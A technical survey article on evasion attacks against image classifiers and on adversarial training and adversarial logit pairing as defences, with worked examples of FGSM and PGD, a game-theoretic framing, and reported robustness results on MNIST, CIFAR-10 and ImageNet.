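# Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing as defences against evasion attacks, and the game between classifier and attacker

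## Evasion attacks, threat models and the terms of the game

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice or care about. The altered input, which may be an image, email or program file, is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training defends against evasion by training the classifier on inputs attacked against its current parameters. Adversarial logit pairing, a later proposal, adds a penalty on the distance between the classifier's outputs for a clean input and for its attacked copy. With either defence, the attacker can study the finished classifier and respond to it, so the subject draws on game theory as well as machine learning.

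### From input to loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and assigns it to one of K classes. A neural network first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the paper that proposed the defence of that name, write as z = f(x). A logit can be any real number, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

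p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only the gaps between logits matter. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the prediction but raises the top probability to 0.87, so a network can become more or less confident without changing its predictions.

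Cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class y, so it is higher when that probability is lower. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, changes the input in repeated small steps.

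### Evasion, poisoning and the early work

Evasion attacks target a model that has already been trained, whereas poisoning attacks happen during training. In the attack taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a poisoner inserts or modifies training data or tampers with the model's parameters, while an evader changes only the inputs that arrive after deployment. For example, a spammer can poison a filter by planting misleading messages in its training data, or evade it once it is in service by misspelling "lottery". Some backdoor attacks need both, since the attacker trains the model to react to a hidden trigger and later puts the trigger into an input. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) explains that evasion is also easier to compute, because the attacker can work on each input separately, whereas a poisoner has to anticipate the effect of retraining.

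The first targets were linear spam filters, which Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed in the mid-2000s to have adversarial examples. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find such examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first released in 2013, attacked support vector machines and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, looked identical to the originals, and one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs. The best-known example, a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an imperceptible change to its pixels, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining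 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The field has since expanded beyond image classifiers, and NIST (2026) built its newest draft taxonomy, out for comment in November, around attacks on AI agents.

### What the attacker may change, know and want

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's capabilities, knowledge and goals. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can replace the photograph with a different one.

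Threat models usually define the attacker's capability by a norm and a budget. The norm measures the size of the change from x to x′, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. The ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed entries, which suits inputs made of binary features.

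An attack budget, ε, can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the pixel values. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Kannan and colleagues set ε at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) gives the same budget as 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, both groups use 16 on the 255 scale or its equivalent, about 6% of the range, though Mosbach and colleagues use a reduced version of the collection. At ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget.

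Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm limit. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a classifier that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. That seems right, but robustness to small ℓ∞ changes is little evidence that a classifier will withstand changes such as a wig or a sticker.

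A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker does not. Definitions of "black-box" vary widely. Kannan and colleagues forbid their black-box attacker even to query the model, while NIST allows queries and puts a range of "gray-box" cases in between. An attacker with no access at all can still train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the resulting examples also fool the target. White-box testing is the stricter standard, and it follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable secret is public.

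The last part of the threat model is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, or C(x′) ≠ y in the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C(x′) is the predicted class. A targeted attacker wants a specific wrong class t, chosen in advance, so the attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse, so resisting targeted attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting untargeted ones.

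The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates depends on the classes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes, and an attacker working within the budget can make the network misclassify a photograph of a beagle only as "foxhound". An untargeted attack can succeed on that photograph every time, but if the evaluator draws a target at random from the 999 wrong classes, the attack can reach it only once in 999 tries on average. If most photographs were like this one, the classifier would look nearly immune under random targets, even though untargeted attacks could succeed on most photographs.

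Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet because untargeted scores count confusing two similar dog breeds as a failure, which they did not consider meaningful. This is a fair point about which errors do harm, but robustness to targeted attacks does not establish robustness to untargeted ones. Untargeted robustness is the stronger claim, and *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) ranks the two the same way. This ranking applies to the attacker's goals and may not hold for particular attack implementations. Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because the two kinds of search optimize different quantities.

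### A linear classifier, attacked by hand

A simple classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let the weights be w = (2, −1) and the input x = (0.5, 0.2), with true label +1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier correctly outputs +1.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞ can move each of the two inputs by up to 0.3 in either direction. The first input has a positive weight, so the attacker lowers it to 0.2, which reduces the score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it to 0.5, which reduces the score by another 0.3. The new score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier predicts −1.

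No other permitted change does more damage. Each input contributes at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the attacker can collect all those contributions together, so the worst shift costs

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

which here is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. For an input with label y, either +1 or −1, the classifier survives every attack within the budget exactly when y times the score exceeds this cost. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print for training multiplies the cost by y as well, which is right only for the label +1.) In the example the break-even budget is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27.

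Images are so exposed because the sum has one term per input, and even a small image has many pixels. An MNIST digit has 784, so at ε = 0.25 the worst shift moves the score by 196 times the average absolute weight, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model of this type to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits shifted by the worst-case rule at ε = 0.25.

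### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers want to know a classifier's worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly both as given and after any permitted change. For a linear model, the formula above gives the exact value. For a deep network, computing it exactly is usually infeasible because it would mean ruling out an error at every point in the permitted region, so researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly.

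That count is accuracy under attack, and it can only err by being too high, because finding an adversarial example proves that an input is vulnerable, while a failed search proves little. In the two-input example, suppose an attacker who does not know the rule tries random points in the permitted square. The points that flip the answer fill a small triangle in one corner, about 0.7% of the area, and a hundred random tries miss it about half the time. An evaluator who stops after those misses wrongly records the input as robust. Mosbach and colleagues note that an upper bound of this kind can be arbitrarily loose, because a better attack may exist that nobody has run.

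A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given input. The share of inputs with certificates is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. For example, if an attack leaves 600 of 1,000 test images correctly classified and 350 images have certificates, worst-case accuracy is between 35% and 60%. The 250 images that the attack left correctly classified but that have no certificate may be safe, or a stronger attack may cause the classifier to mislabel them.

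Formal verification, one way to certify a network, scales badly with the network's size. Randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, does scale to ImageNet, as NIST notes, but its guarantee is for ℓ2 changes and covers only part of the test set. Certificates also apply only to the inputs that were checked, not to new ones. Most of the evidence about adversarial training and logit pairing therefore consists of upper bounds on robustness, which cannot rank two defences. A defence with 60% accuracy under attack may be worse than one with 55% if the attack was poorly suited to the first. Evaluators can tighten the bound by counting an input as correct only if it survives every attack they tried, and by designing attacks, called adaptive attacks, for the particular defence.

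### Players, payoffs and the order of moves

Game theory models the contest as a game between two players. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses how to alter inputs, and each pair of choices gives each player a payoff. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, for instance when the defender's payoff is accuracy under attack and the attacker's is the negative of that accuracy.

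Suppose the defender has two classifiers available and the attacker two attacks, with these (invented) accuracies in per cent:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40 | 80 |
| Classifier B | 70 | 50 |

A best response is the move that serves a player best given the other's move. The attacker's best response to classifier A is attack 1. The defender does better against attack 1 with classifier B, the attacker does better against B with attack 2, and the defender does better against attack 2 with A, so the cycle repeats. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each player sticks to a single move.

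The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the defender uses A one time in three and B otherwise, accuracy averages 60% against either attack. It also averages 60% with either classifier if the attacker uses each attack half the time, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such an equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The guarantee does not automatically extend to real classifiers and perturbations, because there are infinitely many of each.

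The order of play also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. A defender who must commit to a single classifier picks B and gets 50%, because the attacker responds with attack 2. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would get 70%. In white-box evasion the defender moves first, because the attacker studies the model after its release. A defender who can commit to the one-in-three mixture gets 60% again, provided the attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier was drawn. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness of this kind as something a defender may keep secret.

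Whether the game is zero-sum depends on who is attacking. Biggio and colleagues give the example of spam, where the filter's owner wants legitimate mail sorted accurately and the spammer wants the advertisement to appeal to readers. If the filter throws away a customer's invoices, its owner is harmed but the spammer gains nothing.

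## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by attacking it during training. The defender attacks each training image using the network's current parameters, then adjusts those parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked image. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their attack was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical a year later with a much faster attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote the contest between attacker and defender as one optimisation problem, and most later work starts from that formulation.

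### The objective

The defender looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, S is the set of changes the budget allows, L is the loss, and E is the average over labelled inputs (x, y).

In the formula, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to a labelled input can cause. The outer minimum is over the network's parameters, which are chosen to make the average of these highest losses across all inputs as low as possible. The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker moves second, after seeing the parameters, and can choose a different change for every input. This makes the defender the leader in a zero-sum Stackelberg game whose payoff is the loss. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

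A low value of the objective would guarantee that few inputs have adversarial examples within the budget. A network can misclassify an input only if it gives the true class a probability of one half or less, which makes the cross-entropy loss at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the worst-case loss averaged 0.07, at most about 10% of inputs could have such an example. For a deep network, however, training uses an attack that only approximates the inner maximum, so a low training loss does not provide this guarantee.

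### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer, which is to shift every input by ε in whichever direction hurts. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same rule to a deep network by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small change δ raises the loss by about g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n. Under ℓ∞ this sum is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, which gives

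x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient per input. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that the attack gave a network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.25, and that training on a mixture of clean and FGSM inputs cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the gain came from training on perturbations chosen to increase the loss.

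FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and works only as well as that approximation holds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the approximation is poor in the direction the attack uses.

A two-input classifier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it outputs +1 when its score is positive, the true label is +1, and changes of δ_1 and δ_2 to the inputs produce the score

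0.6 + 2δ_1 + 0.2δ_2 + 2δ_1δ_2

With a budget of 0.3, the attacker wants to push the score below zero. At the clean input the score rises with both inputs, so FGSM lowers both by 0.3. The score falls to 0.12, so the classifier is still correct. But once δ_1 is below −0.1, lowering the second input raises the score because of the product term. The most damaging change therefore lowers the first input by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, which gives a score of −0.12.

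### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD finds that change because it recomputes the gradient as it moves. Each step is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and a further clip keeps it in the valid pixel range. The word "descent" is a historical accident, since the attack climbs the loss (or, equivalently, descends its negative). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the method projected gradient ascent and describes it as the most common and most effective way in practice to estimate the inner maximum.

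In the example, PGD takes this path with α = 0.1 and a random starting point of (0.05, 0.10). The loss is calculated by first converting the score into a probability with the two-class form of softmax.

| Step | δ_1 | δ_2 | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
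| 4 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| 6 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.75 |

δ_2 falls for the first two steps, as it does under FGSM. At the third step, the gradient has changed sign and δ_2 starts to rise. The fourth step would take δ_1 to −0.35, so the projection returns it to −0.30, and the classifier now misclassifies the input. The perturbation stops changing after the sixth step.

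The basic iterative method, an earlier multi-step attack, used the same update as PGD but always started at the clean input. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports no benefit from training on it with ImageNet. PGD starts at a random point in the permitted region, and Kannan and colleagues credit this random start with making both the attack and the resulting defence stronger. An evaluator can also restart PGD from several random points and count an input as robust only if every run fails.

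The step size and number of steps matter too. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move at most 0.4. That exceeds the budget of 0.3 in either direction, but the permitted range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that evaluators use without tuning. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of its methods well past their default length to check how long attacks need. The step that gave the best result varied from image to image and mostly came after the default stopping point. For some images, even 500 or 1,000 steps may have been too few.

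### The training loop

Training alternates between the attack and an ordinary parameter update:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled training inputs.
2. Move each input to a random point within its permitted region.
3. Run a fixed number of PGD steps on each input, holding the parameters still.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs with their original labels, and take its gradient with respect to the parameters, treating the perturbations as constants.
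5. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient.
6. Return to step 1 with the new parameters.

The attack has to run again at every training step because adversarial examples computed against an earlier version of the network are of little use for finding the current version's weaknesses. A network trained on a fixed set of attacked images would learn to resist those images, but the attacker could then compute new ones. Mądry and colleagues run PGD from only one random start per image in each batch, because training passes over the data many times and each image gets a new random start on every pass.

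### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one

Step 4 looks like a mistake, because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and yet the gradient ignores that dependence. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss within the budget around one input. If the loss varies smoothly with θ and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

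∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in θ shifts the worst perturbation. But δ* already maximizes the loss, so to first order the shift does not increase the loss further, and the defender can ignore it.

The linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.3, provides a check. Its worst-case score is 0.5w_1 + 0.2w_2 − 0.3(|w_1| + |w_2|). At these weights, the derivative with respect to w_1 is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the derivative with respect to w_2 is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Together they equal the attacked input, (0.2, 0.5), which is also the gradient that step 4 would produce for the score.

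Real training breaks the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, many networks contain units whose output has a kink, so the loss isn't smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss this problem because the kinks occupy so little of the space that training will almost never land exactly on one.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations are equally bad. Danskin's theorem then gives the slope of φ in any direction as the largest of the slopes for the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them must reduce the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The original proof shows that φ rises along the gradient and infers that it must fall in the opposite direction, but a function with a kink can rise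 in both directions. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, uses the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1. Its worst case is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is tied. If the attacker returns δ = 1, the defender steps towards negative θ and the worst-case loss rises.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best choice, so no step could have helped. With a second parameter, a gradient step can do harm even when a better step exists. Let the loss be a + 2δb, so that the worst case is a + 2|b|, and suppose training starts at a = b = 0. Lowering a alone would reduce the worst-case loss. But if the attack returns δ = 1, which is optimal here, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size t against it leads to a = −t and b = −2t. This raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 3t, however small the step.

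It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that if the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for logistic regression, the worst-case loss is convex too. The gradient at any of the tied perturbations is then a valid subgradient, and following these with shrinking steps leads to the minimum, if one exists, even if some steps increase the loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks. Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, though not exact ties. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that handles ties properly, and it made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But plain PGD training did better with the components that most modern networks use, and they say that current theory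 can't explain why.

The remaining gap is that the perturbation PGD finds may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the gradient is at least correct for an attacker confined to that region. This is fair, but training on this gradient gives no protection outside that region. Liang and colleagues warn that an attack far from optimal can produce a misleading gradient, and that practitioners generally stop the attack early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, but justifies the method by its good results against the kind of perturbation used in training.

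Because the attack only approximates the worst case, the loss at the attacked input is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A network can reduce this loss by becoming correct throughout the permitted region, or by developing a loss surface so hard to search that the attack misses the remaining errors. The second outcome is gradient masking, which looks the same as real robustness in the training loss. A stronger training attack makes masking harder, which is the main practical argument for PGD over FGSM.

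### What Mądry and colleagues found

The MNIST experiments used ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and a small network with two convolutional layers. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Accuracy under black-box attacks built on other networks never fell below 95.4%.

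CIFAR-10 proved much harder. There they set ε = 8 on the 255 scale and trained with seven PGD steps of size 2. They compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider, under three kinds of training. The figures are white-box accuracies in per cent:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, clean inputs | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
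| Standard width, FGSM inputs | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD inputs | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Ten times wider, clean inputs | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider, FGSM inputs | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ten times wider, PGD inputs | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. These figures are from 2017, and later methods have improved on them.

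The table also shows that increasing the PGD-trained network's capacity by widening it raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked inputs fell. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate a set of points but still cut through the boxes of radius ε around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes may have to be much more complicated.

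The MNIST result probably depends partly on the dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which set pixels below a threshold to zero. The digits are almost pure black and white, so if an attacker raises a background pixel from 0 to 0.3, a threshold of, say, 0.5 sets it back to 0. Thresholding can't protect colour photographs in this way. It doesn't fully explain the robustness on MNIST either, because when Mądry and colleagues built similar features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

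### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that an attacker who uses only first-order information, meaning gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every other first-order attack.

As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Adversarially trained networks showed the same clustering at much lower losses.

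This is good evidence that another run of PGD is unlikely to find a much higher loss on those images. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because all 100,000 runs used the same update and could miss the same high-loss points. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist.

Small differences in loss can also determine whether an input counts as robust. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% when 20 restarts were added. So the conjecture can only apply to PGD run with enough steps and restarts, and a single short run at test time can overstate a defence's robustness.

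The choice of loss is another weak point. Cevher argues that maximising cross-entropy produces weak attacks, because an input can have high cross-entropy and still be classified correctly. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The loss is 1.66 and the answer is correct. If it gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.50, the loss is only 0.80 but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first case over the second. It could instead maximise the gap between the largest wrong logit and the true one, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and it would still need only gradients.

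Mądry and colleagues tried a loss of this type, taken from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner. It was no stronger than PGD on their networks, leaving accuracy at 94.0% on MNIST after 40 steps and 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30. Outside attackers did somewhat better than the group's own black-box tests. In the group's public competition, *mnist challenge* (2017), an entry that used a trained network to generate perturbations reduced accuracy to 92.76% without access to the parameters. That is still above the 89.3% that white-box PGD left, so it doesn't contradict the conjecture. The conjecture seems a fair description of these networks, but it is an observation about their loss surfaces and would need to be tested separately for a defence that produces a different surface.

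### Attacked inputs only, or a mixture

The objective above trains on attacked inputs alone. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead given clean and attacked inputs equal weight:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x′, y)

Kannan and colleagues did the same with PGD instead of FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked copies and gave each copy a weight of 0.3, so attacked images carried only about 23% of the total weight.

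Training on attacked inputs alone minimises the worst-case loss, as if every input will be attacked. This also limits the loss on clean inputs, which can't exceed the worst-case loss because the attacker may leave an input unchanged. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs minimises the average loss for a defender who expects an attack half the time. If both problems were solved exactly, the mixture would give an equal or lower clean training loss, but an equal or higher worst-case training loss, than training on attacked inputs alone.

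Kannan and colleagues nevertheless report that the mixture performs better, and say it helps keep accuracy on clean images high. Any gain under attack would have to come from something the exact argument leaves out, such as easier optimisation or better performance on new images.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on ImageNet by varying the number of attacked images in each batch of 32. They used a one-step attack towards the class that the network considered least likely, with ε up to 16 on the 255 scale. With no attacked images, accuracy was 78.2% on clean images and 29.7% under the attack at ε = 16. Four attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 65.8% without lowering clean accuracy. With 16, accuracy was 77.6% clean and 75.4% attacked, and with all 32 it was 76.3% and 75.8%. Going from 16 to 32 therefore lowered clean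 accuracy by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4. Because both training and testing used a one-step attack, the results don't show which proportion of attacked images works best against PGD.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture of clean and adversarial examples cut the error rate on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting quirks of its training data. This helps when the dataset is small enough for the network to memorise and hurts when the network already fits its training data poorly, as with ImageNet.

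### The cost

Every PGD step requires a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch, so adding k attack steps multiplies the work by roughly k + 1. For Mądry and colleagues, the factor was about 8 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST. Each attack step starts from the result of the previous one, so extra machines can divide up the images but can't run the steps for a single image in parallel.

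Adversarial training on ImageNet took a lot of computation for its time. Kannan and colleagues used 53 machines with one graphics processor each, including three spares, and training took about six days. FGSM needs only one extra pass, so training with it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way misclassified every image when attacked with PGD.

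## Cheaper training attacks and overfitting

Running PGD on every batch took more computation than many laboratories had, so researchers tried to train with a single attack step, or to reuse gradients that training already computes. These methods can cut training time from days to minutes, but a weak training attack makes gradient masking more likely. Even with a strong training attack, the model can overfit, so that its accuracy under attack falls on new images while it keeps rising on the training images.

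### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on a one-step attack, and it resisted that attack well. When they ran the same attack in many small steps, its accuracy at ε = 16 fell to 1.5%, barely above an ordinary network's 0.7%. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.2% accuracy against 25.9%.

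They also noticed that networks trained and tested on FGSM could be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and they concluded that the network had picked up the label from it, an effect they called label leaking. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues show the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure against multi-step attacks to gradient masking. Training had bent the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image pointed the attacker the wrong way. The two-input classifier from the previous section shows how this works. Its score was

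0.6 + 2δ_1 + 0.2δ_2 + 2δ_1δ_2

FGSM lowered the score to 0.12, while the worst permitted change lowered it to −0.12. Suppose training raises the coefficient of the product term from 2 to 4. The gradient at the clean input doesn't change, so FGSM produces the same perturbation, but the score after it rises to 0.30 and the worst-case score drops to −0.30. Training has reduced the loss under FGSM by making the classifier less robust.

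Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary network of the same design, one step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, but on the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. They then used half the budget for a random step before taking the gradient, to escape the sharply curved region around the image. Accuracy fell from 73.4% under the plain one-step attack to 35.2%. Two ordinary gradient steps left it at 41.7%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a gradient first step.

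### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by taking some of the training attacks from other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, each batch uses either the current network or one of several fixed, already trained networks to generate its one-step perturbations. Training the current network can't weaken perturbations that come from a fixed network, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed examples correctly. The defender can also compute these perturbations in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in ordinary one-step training.

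The table gives accuracy in per cent for one ImageNet architecture, Inception ResNet v2, at a budget of about 16 on the 255 scale. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues computed on networks they had kept out of training.

| Training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
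| One-step | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Ensemble | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

Ensemble training helps against transferred attacks, but white-box attackers who took several steps, or began with a random step, did about as well against it as against one-step training. The tests did not include a black-box attacker who queries the network. The ensemble-trained network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition with an average accuracy of 95.3%, on images chosen to be easy, and most of the leading final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but one submitted attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%, so a good average against many attacks was a poor guide to accuracy against the worst one.

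### Reusing gradients: "free" training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, kept the attack on the current network but removed its extra cost. A backward pass can compute the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the pixels together, so one pass can serve both players:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
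2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the parameters, then move the perturbation by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m updates, then go to the next batch.

The defender makes 1/m as many passes over the data, so the total number of updates stays the same. Each attack step is one parameter update out of date because its gradient was computed before that update.

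On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven PGD steps. Free training reached 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD training. Reusing each batch more times lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10.

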